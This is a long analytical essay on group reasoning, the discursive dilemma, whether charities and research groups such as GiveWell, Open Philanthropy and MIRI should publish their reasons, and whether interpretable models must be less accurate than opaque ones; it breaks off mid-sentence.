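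Discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If each member had a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, a majority of a five-person group would solve it less than 1% of the time, so the groups cannot have succeeded by majority vote. One member solving the puzzle and convincing the rest also seems insufficient to explain their success, because only 38% of five-person groups (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% of six-person groups would include someone who would have solved it alone. This estimate is rough, because the 9% represents only three people. If the true rate were 20%, two-thirds of five-person groups would include such a person.

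The most confident person might also have imposed an answer that happened to be right. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested this in 2014 with other reasoning problems. They gave people written arguments against their answers, without showing how confident the writer was. Many people switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

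Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation in 2011. They think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. A person who wants to persuade looks for points that support her own side, so someone reasoning alone tends to collect support for a first guess. A listener has more reason to be critical, since a bad argument could mislead him. When members of a group disagree, each side looks for the other's mistakes.

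A later experiment by Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues supports part of this account. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer was wrong. The experiment shows that people judge others' reasons more strictly than their own, but it doesn't show why humans evolved the ability to reason, which is much harder to test.

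These results apply best to problems where one person can demonstrate the answer to another in words. A student who sees why the 7 matters can explain it in a sentence, but a witness can't explain in the same way how they recognise a face. Discussion also helps less when everybody starts on the same side. Like-minded groups often become more extreme. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this because all the members produce arguments for the same conclusion and nobody has a reason to attack them.

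The groups that solved the puzzles also had no outside audience. Their members gave reasons to people who could question them immediately, and they had little to lose by admitting a mistake. The experiments are good evidence that exchanging reasons within a group helps, but they don't show that the group would do better in public.

### Whether people accept the decision

Publicity may make people more willing to accept a decision even if it does not improve the decision. De Fine Licht, Naurin and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by asking people to read fictional accounts of representatives making decisions at a school. The accounts varied in how much outsiders could learn about the decision and in how the representatives behaved.

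Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, but representatives could also gain acceptance by deciding behind closed doors and then justifying the decision carefully. Letting people see the discussion worked better than giving them the reasons afterwards only when the discussion came close to the philosophers' ideal. A real committee that bargains or squabbles may therefore gain more acceptance from a good explanation than from an open meeting.

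People who read a short story about a school can't compare the published reasons with what happened in the room, and they have less at stake than parents whose own school is closing.

In another experiment, de Fine Licht found that transparency did less to increase acceptance when officials had to weigh people's lives or health against money than when they were deciding about culture and leisure. A town council may therefore gain more goodwill by explaining why it closed a swimming pool than a health service would by explaining which patients will go without a drug.

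## Can a group give consistent reasons and still reach the best decision?

A town council that explains why it closed a swimming pool usually gives a single set of reasons, although its members may have voted for the closure for different reasons. But even if every councillor reasons correctly, each reason for a decision may have majority support while most councillors reject the decision itself. The council then has to either overrule a majority on some point or publicly contradict itself.

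### Three judges and a contract

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if the contract was valid and he breached its terms.

| | Valid contract? | Breach of its terms? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

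Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, so the way the court counts its votes determines who wins. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who had named this the doctrinal paradox in earlier work, point out that the counting method makes no difference in most cases.

In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each reason and derives its decision from the results, so it finds the defendant liable. In the conclusion-based procedure, members reach their own answers and the group votes only on the decision, so it finds him not liable. Any group that bases its decisions on shared reasons can face this choice, which *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) calls the discursive dilemma.

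An outsider can check a premise-based decision by asking whether the majority was right about the contract and about the breach. The conclusion-based procedure gives the court a verdict but no collective reasons for it. Judges A and B could each publish an opinion explaining why the defendant is not liable, but their opinions would contradict each other on both questions.

The premise-based procedure can also produce a decision that nobody supports. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still has a two-to-one majority, so the premise-based procedure commits them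 to the sacrifice.

### What List and Pettit proved

Methods other than majority voting also have this problem. List and Pettit's theorem covers any rule that turns members' yes-or-no judgements into group judgements. It applies to groups of at least two members who judge at least two separate propositions, such as "the contract was valid" and "the conduct breached its terms", as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

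The theorem assumes that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if the member accepts either each proposition or its negation, and consistent if she never accepts both. They are deductively closed if she accepts every proposition under discussion that follows from others she accepts. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgements will also have these properties if it meets three conditions:

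- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The three judges illustrate the proof. Two of them accept that the contract was valid, two accept that it was breached, and two accept that it was not both valid and breached. Because the three claims have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat them alike. The court contradicts itself if it accepts all three. It also contradicts itself if it rejects all three, because completeness then requires it to accept that the contract was both valid and breached, after rejecting each of those claims.

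A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one person decide, which violates anonymity. The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because majorities settle the premises but not the conclusion. A group could also accept only propositions that a very large majority supports, but then it would often have no view. With three questions to settle, List and Pettit's safe threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree, and this court could not decide anything.

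Discussion before the vote may help by bringing members' views closer together. Members don't have to agree completely, as long as they can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's judgements are as consistent as that person's. But a group can't count on its members' views lining up this way.

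The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some combination of judgements, but not that failures are common. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

### Which procedure finds the truth?

If a question has a right answer, we can compare procedures by how likely they are to find it. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) uses Condorcet's jury theorem to do this. The theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

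The shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department deciding whether to give a colleague a permanent post. The candidate must be good at both teaching and research. Suppose half of all candidates are good at teaching, half are good at research, and the two qualities are independent. Three professors vote, and each judges each quality correctly 60% of the time, with all their judgments independent.

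The chance that all three are right about a candidate's teaching is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. A majority is therefore right about teaching 64.8% of the time, and about research equally often.

Under the premise-based procedure, the department recognises a candidate who is good at both only if it is right about both qualities, which has a probability of 0.648², or 42.0%. If the candidate is good at only one, the department errs only when it is wrong about the missing quality and right about the other, so it decides correctly with probability 1 − 0.352 × 0.648, or 77.2%. If the candidate is good at neither, it errs only when it is wrong about both, so the probability is 1 − 0.352², or 87.6%.

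Under the conclusion-based procedure, each professor combines her own two judgements before voting. By the same reasoning, she is right with probability 0.36, 0.76 or 0.84, depending on the candidate. If each of three voters is right with probability *x*, their majority is right with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

| Candidate is good at | Share of candidates | One professor is right | Conclusion-based vote is right | Premise-based vote is right |
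|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 36% | 29.5% | 42.0% |
| Only one | 50% | 76% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Neither | 25% | 84% | 93.1% | 87.6% |
| All candidates | 100% | 68% | 73.4% | 71.0% |

So the conclusion-based vote is slightly more accurate. But if the professors judge each quality correctly 80% of the time, the premise-based vote is more accurate. It is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the conclusion-based vote.

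### Why the order reverses

If a majority thinks a candidate is good at both teaching and research, there is also a majority for each quality. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) observes, the premise-based procedure therefore accepts everything that the conclusion-based procedure accepts. With three voters, the procedures disagree only when the votes fall as they did in the court, where one person accepted both premises, another accepted only the first, and the third accepted only the second. The candidate then gets the post only under the premise-based procedure. This happens in 8.6% of cases when the professors are right 60% of the time, and in 3.8% when they are right 80%.

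In these cases each quality has two votes for it and one against. One favourable vote cancels the unfavourable one, leaving as much evidence as a single professor's favourable opinion. If professors are right 60% of the time, the candidate has each quality with probability 0.6 and both with probability 0.36, so the department should refuse. At 80% the probability of both is 0.64, and it should say yes. The better procedure changes at an accuracy of about 70.7%, because the probability of both qualities is then one half.

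This also explains why an earlier guess was wrong. In an appendix to the 2001 paper, Pettit and Rabinowicz calculated the results for voters who are right two-thirds of the time, and suggested that the conclusion-based procedure does better if only the verdict matters. But the premise-based procedure does better once voters are slightly more accurate than that. They also overestimated the conclusion-based procedure's lead by averaging a voter's accuracy over all the situations before working out how often a majority would be right. This gave 81.1%, whereas treating each situation separately gives 78.3%, against 77.4% for the premise-based procedure.

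Which procedure does better also depends on how many candidates meet each standard. At a demanding university where only 30% do, a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence that a candidate meets a standard, and the professors would have to be right about 85% of the time for the premise-based procedure to do better. If 70% met each standard, the professors would have to be right only 51% of the time.

The premise-based procedure is more accurate than the conclusion-based vote in larger groups. With 11 professors who are each right about each quality 60% of the time, it is right 78.4% of the time, against 77.6% for the conclusion-based vote. With 101 professors, the figures are about 98% and 75%. Each professor recognises a candidate who is good at both only 36% of the time, so a large department voting on the conclusion will almost never approve one.

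It is still right 75% of the time because three-quarters of the candidates don't deserve the post. A department that refused everyone without reading the applications would be right just as often, and more often than three professors with 60% accuracy under either procedure. A procedure can therefore look good on a single accuracy figure merely because it rejects most candidates. If missing an excellent colleague is worse than appointing a mediocre one, the department may prefer the premise-based vote even when it is wrong more often.

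### Being right for the right reasons

A department can also reach the right decision for the wrong reasons, such as refusing someone for poor research when her research is excellent but her teaching is poor. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also compare how often each procedure reaches the right answer for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when the majority vote on each quality is correct, and the conclusion-based procedure does so when a majority of voters are each right about both qualities.

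By this standard, the premise-based procedure succeeds 42.0% of the time when the professors are 60% accurate, compared with 29.5% for the conclusion-based procedure. When they are 80% accurate, the figures are 80.3% and 70.5%. The premise-based procedure does better for any group size and any level of accuracy between 0 and 100%, because whenever most voters are right about both qualities, most are also right about each one, but the reverse isn't always true. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalise the model and also favour the premise-based procedure when the group wants to get both the reasons and the decision right.

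The reasons matter in practice if somebody will use them later. If they are misleading, the rejected candidate may spend a year improving her research when she should have worked on her teaching. If the department only wants to fill one post and nobody will consult its reasons, they matter less.

All these results assume that the voters make independent mistakes, but professors who read the same misleading reference may all misjudge the candidate. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both the jury theorem's assumption that voters are competent and its assumption that they are independent.

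The calculations also assume that people vote honestly, but Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the premise-based procedure gives them a reason not to. Judge A thinks the contract was valid but the defendant is not liable. If she votes that the contract was invalid, the court reaches the verdict she believes is right, but it publishes a reason that most of its members think is false. The conclusion-based procedure removes this incentive, though Pettit argues that it makes prejudice easier to hide, because members never have to state their view of each premise.

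A premise-based decision also depends on how the group divides the question. Suppose an appellant should get a new trial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced her to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, although two judges think she should have a new trial. Pettit agrees that it seems wrong to refuse her one. He suggests that the court could vote on whether at least one of the grounds holds, or dismiss a ground only if the judges reject it unanimously. Either might work, but if the judges choose how to frame the question after seeing the votes, they are choosing the result.

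### Standing by reasons over time

Many groups never vote on reasons, and their members often support the same policy for different reasons. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that these groups still face the dilemma, because their past decisions limit what they can consistently decide later.

In his example, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Suppose the party has three equal factions and rules out borrowing.

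| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Faction B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Faction C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The majority's budget doesn't add up, although each faction's does. Pettit argues that a party which tolerates this will be less effective, because actions based on conflicting judgements can't all serve the same purpose. It will also lose credibility with its members and the voters. He thinks the party should usually make its later decision consistent with its earlier ones, and so decide against spending more elsewhere. It may sometimes abandon an earlier commitment instead, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its commitments.

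In his 2001 paper, Pettit adds that people can hold such a group to its stated reasons. If the group accepts that these reasons bind it, a critic can show that a new decision conflicts with them and expect the group to change either the decision or the reasons. A group that votes on each issue afresh can reply that its members voted that way.

Consistency makes the party's budget possible but does not guarantee that it is the right one. If the March decision is mistaken, building on it will lead to more mistakes, so the party has to be willing to reopen old questions when it learns something new. The outcome also depends on the order of the votes. If the party had voted on other spending in June, the majority would have approved an increase, and the party would have had to cut defence in September.

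## Should a group that aims at results ever keep its reasons private?

People can hold a group to its reasons only if they know what those reasons are. A group that cares mainly about results may prefer to keep them private, because explaining them takes time, discourages odd ideas and can help opponents. Moral philosophers have argued for over a century about whether good results could justify such secrecy. A few charities and research groups have faced this choice and explained their decisions in writing.

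### Acts that are right only in secret

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that does the most good overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick drew from this the awkward conclusion that an act that does good in secret might do harm if everybody heard about it, because telling people about an act has consequences of its own.

Suppose the charitable foundation forbids its staff to fund their friends, and one officer correctly judges that a friend's project is the best on the list. Funding it quietly would help more people, but if her colleagues found out, they would start funding their own friends and choose badly. On Sidgwick's view, the grant is right if it stays secret and wrong if it does not. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) recall in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* that he divided society into "enlightened utilitarians", who could live by complicated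 rules with exceptions, and everybody else. He also thought utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about the doctrine that secrecy can make an act right.

The argument assumes that only consequences make an act right, that some people can reliably recognise the exceptions, and that they can keep them secret. Even a utilitarian can doubt the last two assumptions. Suppose the officer's grant does 10 units more good than the next best one, and discovery would do 100 units of harm. She should make the grant only if the chance of discovery is below 10%, but she may underestimate that chance because she wants to help her friend. The risk also grows with the number of secrets. If the foundation has 20 secrets and each has a 5% chance of coming out, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Donors who discover one may doubt everything else the foundation has told them. And if her reasons are secret,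 nobody can tell her that she has misjudged the project.

John Rawls took the opposite view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He required that everyone in a society be able to know its principles of justice, which philosophers call the publicity condition. He argued that these principles set the terms on which free and equal people cooperate, and that people can't justify their claims to one another with principles they have never heard of. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, similarly requires that moral rules be suitable for teaching to children and for being "widely known and explicitly recognized." He is also a consequentialist, but he judges rules, rather than individual acts, by their results.

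Bernard Williams objected to the society Sidgwick's doctrine would produce. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because an elite would manage other people by principles it did not disclose to them. His objection assumes that this relationship is wrong even when the elite manages things well. Someone who cares only about consequences will not accept this, though they might still worry that an unaccountable elite will manage things badly.

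In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. They argue that if we accept that some acts may be right only if done in secret, we can see why we should accept consequentialism even though we disapprove of some of its implications. For example, the officer's colleagues might do well to condemn all favouritism, because the habit prevents many bad grants. Their disapproval would then be useful without showing that her grant was wrong. This answers the objection that Sidgwick's conclusion feels wrong, but it doesn't help the officer work out whether her grant is one of the exceptions.

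Defending secrecy can also make people trust the defender somewhat less. Singer publicly recommended giving roughly 10% of one's income to charity, much less than the economist Bryan Caplan thinks utilitarianism demands. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan suspects Singer of understating his real view to avoid putting people off, and he treats the 2010 paper as strong confirmation. The paper does not prove this, since Singer could have changed his mind or chosen a target that people would meet. But Singer can't easily clear himself by denying it, because someone hiding his view would deny it too.

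Rawls and Hooker require principles and rules to be public, but particular decisions can still be private. Judges deliberate behind closed doors under a rule that everyone knows and can debate. The officer's secret exception would not meet this requirement, but a foundation could meet it by announcing that it will not explain certain grants and saying why. GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all explained their policies publicly in this way.

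### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell recommends charities to the public, and its founders made transparency a core value. Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, describes how much work this took. Before GiveWell published most pages, a staff member who had not helped write them checked their statements. Writing about GiveWell's successes and failures also meant writing about those of charities, so GiveWell let charities comment on drafts, which sometimes led to months of negotiation. If a charity withdrew, GiveWell published only a note that the charity had declined to take part.

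Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders, still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Drafting made the staff think more clearly, and charities corrected them on key points. He doubted that any reader checked most of the claims, but readers could pick one that looked questionable and follow the notes to its source. Even a reader who checks ten claims at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error if one claim in ten is wrong.

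Karnofsky also ran Open Philanthropy, which began as a project within GiveWell and makes grants in areas such as scientific research, criminal justice and the risks of advanced AI. By 2016 he thought it needed a different policy. His *Hits-based Giving* (2016) argues for funding projects that will probably fail but would do enormous good if they succeeded. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 have the same expected value. The second is harder to defend in public, especially if the case for it rests on years of conversations with experts. Karnofsky feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid such grants, a distortion that Nguyen calls limitation.

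His historical examples include Katharine McCormick, whom one historian credits as the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He concedes that people remember the successes and may forget many similar failures. The examples suggest that a donor can do a great deal of good by backing an unpopular idea, but they don't show that McCormick would have refused to fund the research if she had had to publish her reasons.

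In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, gives several reasons. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk, which still contained only an outline of the argument. Most of the useful criticism had come from specialists, and little from the general public. Publishing the plans of groups that campaign on policy could help their opponents, and readers might misunderstand unusual grants or harass the people involved. GiveWell kept its stricter policy on openness because its main purpose was to give recommendations the public could check.

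The 70 hours are good evidence that publishing takes a lot of time. The shortage of useful criticism is weaker evidence that publishing brings little benefit because, as Karnofsky says, readers had not seen the full case and so had less to criticise. He gives no example of a good grant that the staff rejected because it would have been hard to explain.

Some of what Open Philanthropy withheld would have helped outsiders judge its decisions. Karnofsky acknowledges in the essay on hits-based giving that staff were often friends with the people they funded or took advice from, and that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective giving. He argues that excluding friends' ideas could mean missing the best projects. To limit bias, staff had to disclose relevant connections to the people approving a grant. But in August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about its staff's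 relationships with the groups it worked with. There may have been good privacy reasons for this, but the relationships were not too complex to explain, since one sentence can say that an officer and a grantee are friends.

It is much harder to establish whether the grants got better. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, the most in its history, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This shows that donors were willing to give it money, but it doesn't show what the money achieved.

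Coefficient Giving has also published rough estimates of cost-effectiveness. It had given about $100 million each to American policy work and scientific research, and about $300 million on GiveWell's recommendations. It estimates that giving cash to people in poverty produces benefits worth 100 times the cost, and it expected many of the policy and science grants to exceed that. Relatively few seemed likely to reach 1,000 times, roughly the high-end estimate for GiveWell's top charities that still needed money.

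The grants whose reasons outsiders could check come out ahead in this comparison, but they also went to different causes, and malaria nets might be a better use of money than policy research however much anyone publishes about either. The funder also made the estimates itself and calls them "extremely rough".

Comparing Open Philanthropy before and after September 2016 would not settle the matter either. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that its main goal for 2016 was to make more grants, and the team grew little that year. The greater workload could therefore explain any change in the quality of grants. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, its former project, are also not independent cases. GiveWell reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends.

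A funder could run a better test by randomly choosing which proposals staff would have to explain publicly and telling them at the start. Years later, independent evaluators who did not know which group each grant was in could assess the results. But the test would have to be large if most of the grants were unlikely to succeed. The funder would need nearly 700 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%.

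### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has worked on how to make advanced AI safe. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, worried that research on safe AI could also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it was hard to predict which findings would. He compared two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, helps engineers keep track of errors but does not make their computers faster. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop programs that can. MIRI could safely publish a discovery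 like interval arithmetic, but one like probability theory might speed up the development of more powerful AI.

Soares also argues that privacy helps researchers think. Those who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and talking about a wider range of ideas. They could also stop worrying about how the work would look to others. Soares expected privacy to speed up the work significantly overall, although he thought it would make recruiting, fundraising and getting useful criticism harder.

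The reports from the retreats resemble what Bernstein's factory workers said about their curtains. But Bernstein could also count the devices the workers made, whereas MIRI had only its researchers' impressions. A retreat takes people away from their email and ordinary duties, so the researchers might have felt freer there even if they had planned to publish everything.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than those of existing machine learning. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the problem was how they had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

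He does not mention secrecy as a cause, but it could have contributed to two of the problems he names. An outside mathematician might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or suggested a better way to do the work. It is equally possible that the project would have failed in public too, perhaps more slowly. Most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the research.

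MIRI also published some work during these years, including new mathematical models of agents. That work can't serve as a comparison group, because MIRI chose what to publish and warned that it was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The pessimism also wasn't limited to private research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought it very unlikely that the whole field of AI alignment, most of which published its results, would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

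The evidence on fundraising is a little clearer. A few days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) opened an appeal that raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. In 2020 MIRI received over $6 million, roughly two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. So MIRI could still raise substantial sums under the policy, at least from people who already knew it, though it might have raised more if donors could have seen the work.

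Donors could have learned more if they had known in advance what would count as progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (March 2018) set out how much progress MIRI expected in several areas of research. A group could do the same for private projects by giving sealed predictions to an outsider, who would open them on an agreed date. This would show donors how often the group's predictions about its progress were right without revealing its methods.

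### Publishing the reasons but not the discussions

Groups can also disclose part of their reasoning. At Open Philanthropy, staff recommended a grant in an internal document, and other staff wrote a public version after decision-makers approved the basic case. Karnofsky hoped this would let people focus on choosing good grants. The arrangement also keeps early doubts and disagreements private, so staff can change their minds without embarrassment.

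The public version then has to be faithful to the internal one. Its writers did not make the decision, and they had to consider the grantee's feelings and the funder's reputation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the person who investigated the grant approved the text, and sometimes the grantee also reviewed it. Both could catch mistakes, but neither had much incentive to insist on including an unflattering reason. The arrangement also only partly removes the temptation to choose grants that are easy to defend, because staff know that somebody will have to defend the grant later.

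Publishing reasons also takes time. *EA Funds has a public grants database* reports that managers at EA Funds, another grant-making organisation, used to publish their reasons for each grant but found this time-consuming. The organisation launched a database that gives the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project. The database shows where the money went, but a reader who thinks a grant was a mistake can't tell which step of the reasoning to challenge.

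Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, looked for a way to give reasons with less effort. He points out that GiveWell's review of a single charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, has 125 endnotes, and thinks this level of detail isn't worth the effort for most analysts. In his 2017 guide, he recommends starting with a summary that links to the details, showing which considerations matter most, and saying how confident the writer is in each major claim and what supports it. The support may be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, or a vague impression from conversations. He also recommends that writers who can't share most of their reasons say so.

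A foundation officer could write that she is 60% confident an applicant will succeed, mainly because two former colleagues praised him, and that she has not checked his accounts. This takes a minute to write, and a critic would then know where to look. Readers still can't verify her conversation with the colleagues, and they need to see many of her forecasts before they can judge whether her 60% is reliable.

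### Waiting before publishing

Delaying disclosure works best when the risk of disclosing is temporary. For example, opponents can use a campaign's plans before a vote but gain much less from them afterward. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the organization usually lists a grant within a few months and sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. In rare cases it publishes nothing, such as when publication could endanger the recipient. The organization stopped producing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025.

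Delaying publication does less to encourage candour if people expect to still care about their reputations when the record comes out. The Federal Reserve waits five years to publish its transcripts, and newer members still became more cautious. Delay is also a poor safeguard against dangerous knowledge, because a discovery that helps people build more powerful AI may be just as useful to them in five years. Soares foresaw "potentially very long delays" for this reason.

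Delay also postpones correction. If the foundation makes ten grants a year on the same false assumption and publishes its reasons after five years, it will have made about 50 such grants before an outsider can object. Soares acknowledges that other researchers may also waste time repeating the discovery.

### Letting a trusted outsider look

Confidential review can help a group correct its mistakes early and without publicity. Open Philanthropy shares extra information with people it trusts to keep it private, and Soares wanted to be able to show particular findings to other closed research groups. The reviewer can be an expert, so the group does not have to simplify its reasons. The group can also show the reviewer plans that opponents would exploit.

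However, a group that chooses its own reviewer may choose someone who thinks as it does. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the foundation's errors but spoiled some correct decisions raised its accuracy from 80% to 88%. If a like-minded reviewer caught only 15% of the errors and spoiled as many correct decisions, accuracy would be 79%, lower than with no reviewer. The foundation might never find out, because nobody else would see the cases she reviewed.

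The public would also have to take the reviewer's word that the group's reasons were good. Most of the support for this arrangement, as for the other two, comes from groups describing their own practice, and those groups had already decided that publishing everything had too many drawbacks. Donors would have more reason to trust the reviewer if they chose her and the group agreed in advance to publish her verdict, even if it was unfavourable.

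## Must an AI system that people can follow be less accurate?

Open Philanthropy's staff could have explained more of their grants if they had been willing to spend the time. The developers of many AI systems can't explain individual decisions however long they spend, because the computation has too many parts for a person to follow. They could build simpler systems. For predictions from tables of data, these often make no more mistakes, although developers often assume they would. With language models, researchers have measured a substantial loss of accuracy, though part of it may come from how they trained the models.

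### Simple models and added explanations

Banks, hospitals and courts use models that take a table of facts about people and predict something about each one, such as whether a borrower will repay. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each fact contributes to the prediction. Their simplest example predicts height in centimetres as 15 plus 1.1 times weight in pounds, which gives 174.5 centimetres for someone who weighs 145 pounds. The formula works badly for light people, but anyone can see why. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers is clearly not interpretable, but no sharp line separates interpretable models from uninterpretable ones.

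A developer can instead keep the opaque model and add an explanation, usually by building a simpler model that imitates the opaque one's predictions. The opaque model still makes the decisions, and the developer uses the simpler one to explain them.

Babic and Cohen object that the same decision can then have several explanations. They imagine a law school that predicts applicants' grades from their earlier grades and an admission test. Suppose that in the school's opaque model a higher test score helps up to 165 points and makes no difference above that. An applicant with 167 asks why the school rejected her. If the developer fits the simple model only to applicants within a point of her score, it gives the test no weight. If he fits it to all applicants, it gives the test a good deal of weight, and she may spend months preparing to retake the test even though a higher score would not help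 her.

The imitation can also use different facts from the original model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. A defendant who relied on the imitation would conclude that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, although the model never used his race. (The model could still make more mistakes about one racial group than another.) An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases must misdescribe it in the other 10%, and may give the wrong reasons even when the predictions match.

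### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin would rather use interpretable models from the start, and she calls it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate. She claims that when each column of the table already means something, such as age or income, the difference in accuracy on new cases is usually small. The best model with three rules can't fit past cases better than the best model of any size, because models of any size include every three-rule model. But the aim is to predict new cases, and a complicated model may have fitted accidents in the old ones.

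One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. A computer search produced a much shorter model, which predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

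The short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three facts. But an error on the short form is more likely to change the prediction, because each fact carries more weight.

However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts could have an open tool that works as well, but it does not test whether simple models can match the best complicated ones. A 2018 competition provides better evidence. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one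 won a prize.

Rudin also argues that a model people can follow may end up more accurate, because its developers can find mistakes in their data. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting its results, noticing false assumptions and correcting the data. In another case, a neural network that read chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" printed on some images, which described the machine rather than the patient's lungs. Such a model can score well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. The New York example is from Rudin's own project, and no rival team tried opaque models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from interpretability.

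Rudin's theoretical argument is based on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. Very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that this set is often large. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a model simple enough for people to follow.

Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past borrowers, and the best one classifies 70% of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, so a model that scores 69% may well be just as good. A great many models may score that well, and the bank needs only one that has a handful of rules. Dawes's results are consistent with this argument, since formulas with random weights performed nearly as well as fitted ones in three of his tasks.

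By this argument, a simple, accurate model is likely to exist in many fields but isn't guaranteed in any of them. If the data are plentiful and clean and the pattern in them is complex, every accurate model may have to be complex too.

Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be hard. The program that produced the three arrest rules searches for the model with the lowest value of

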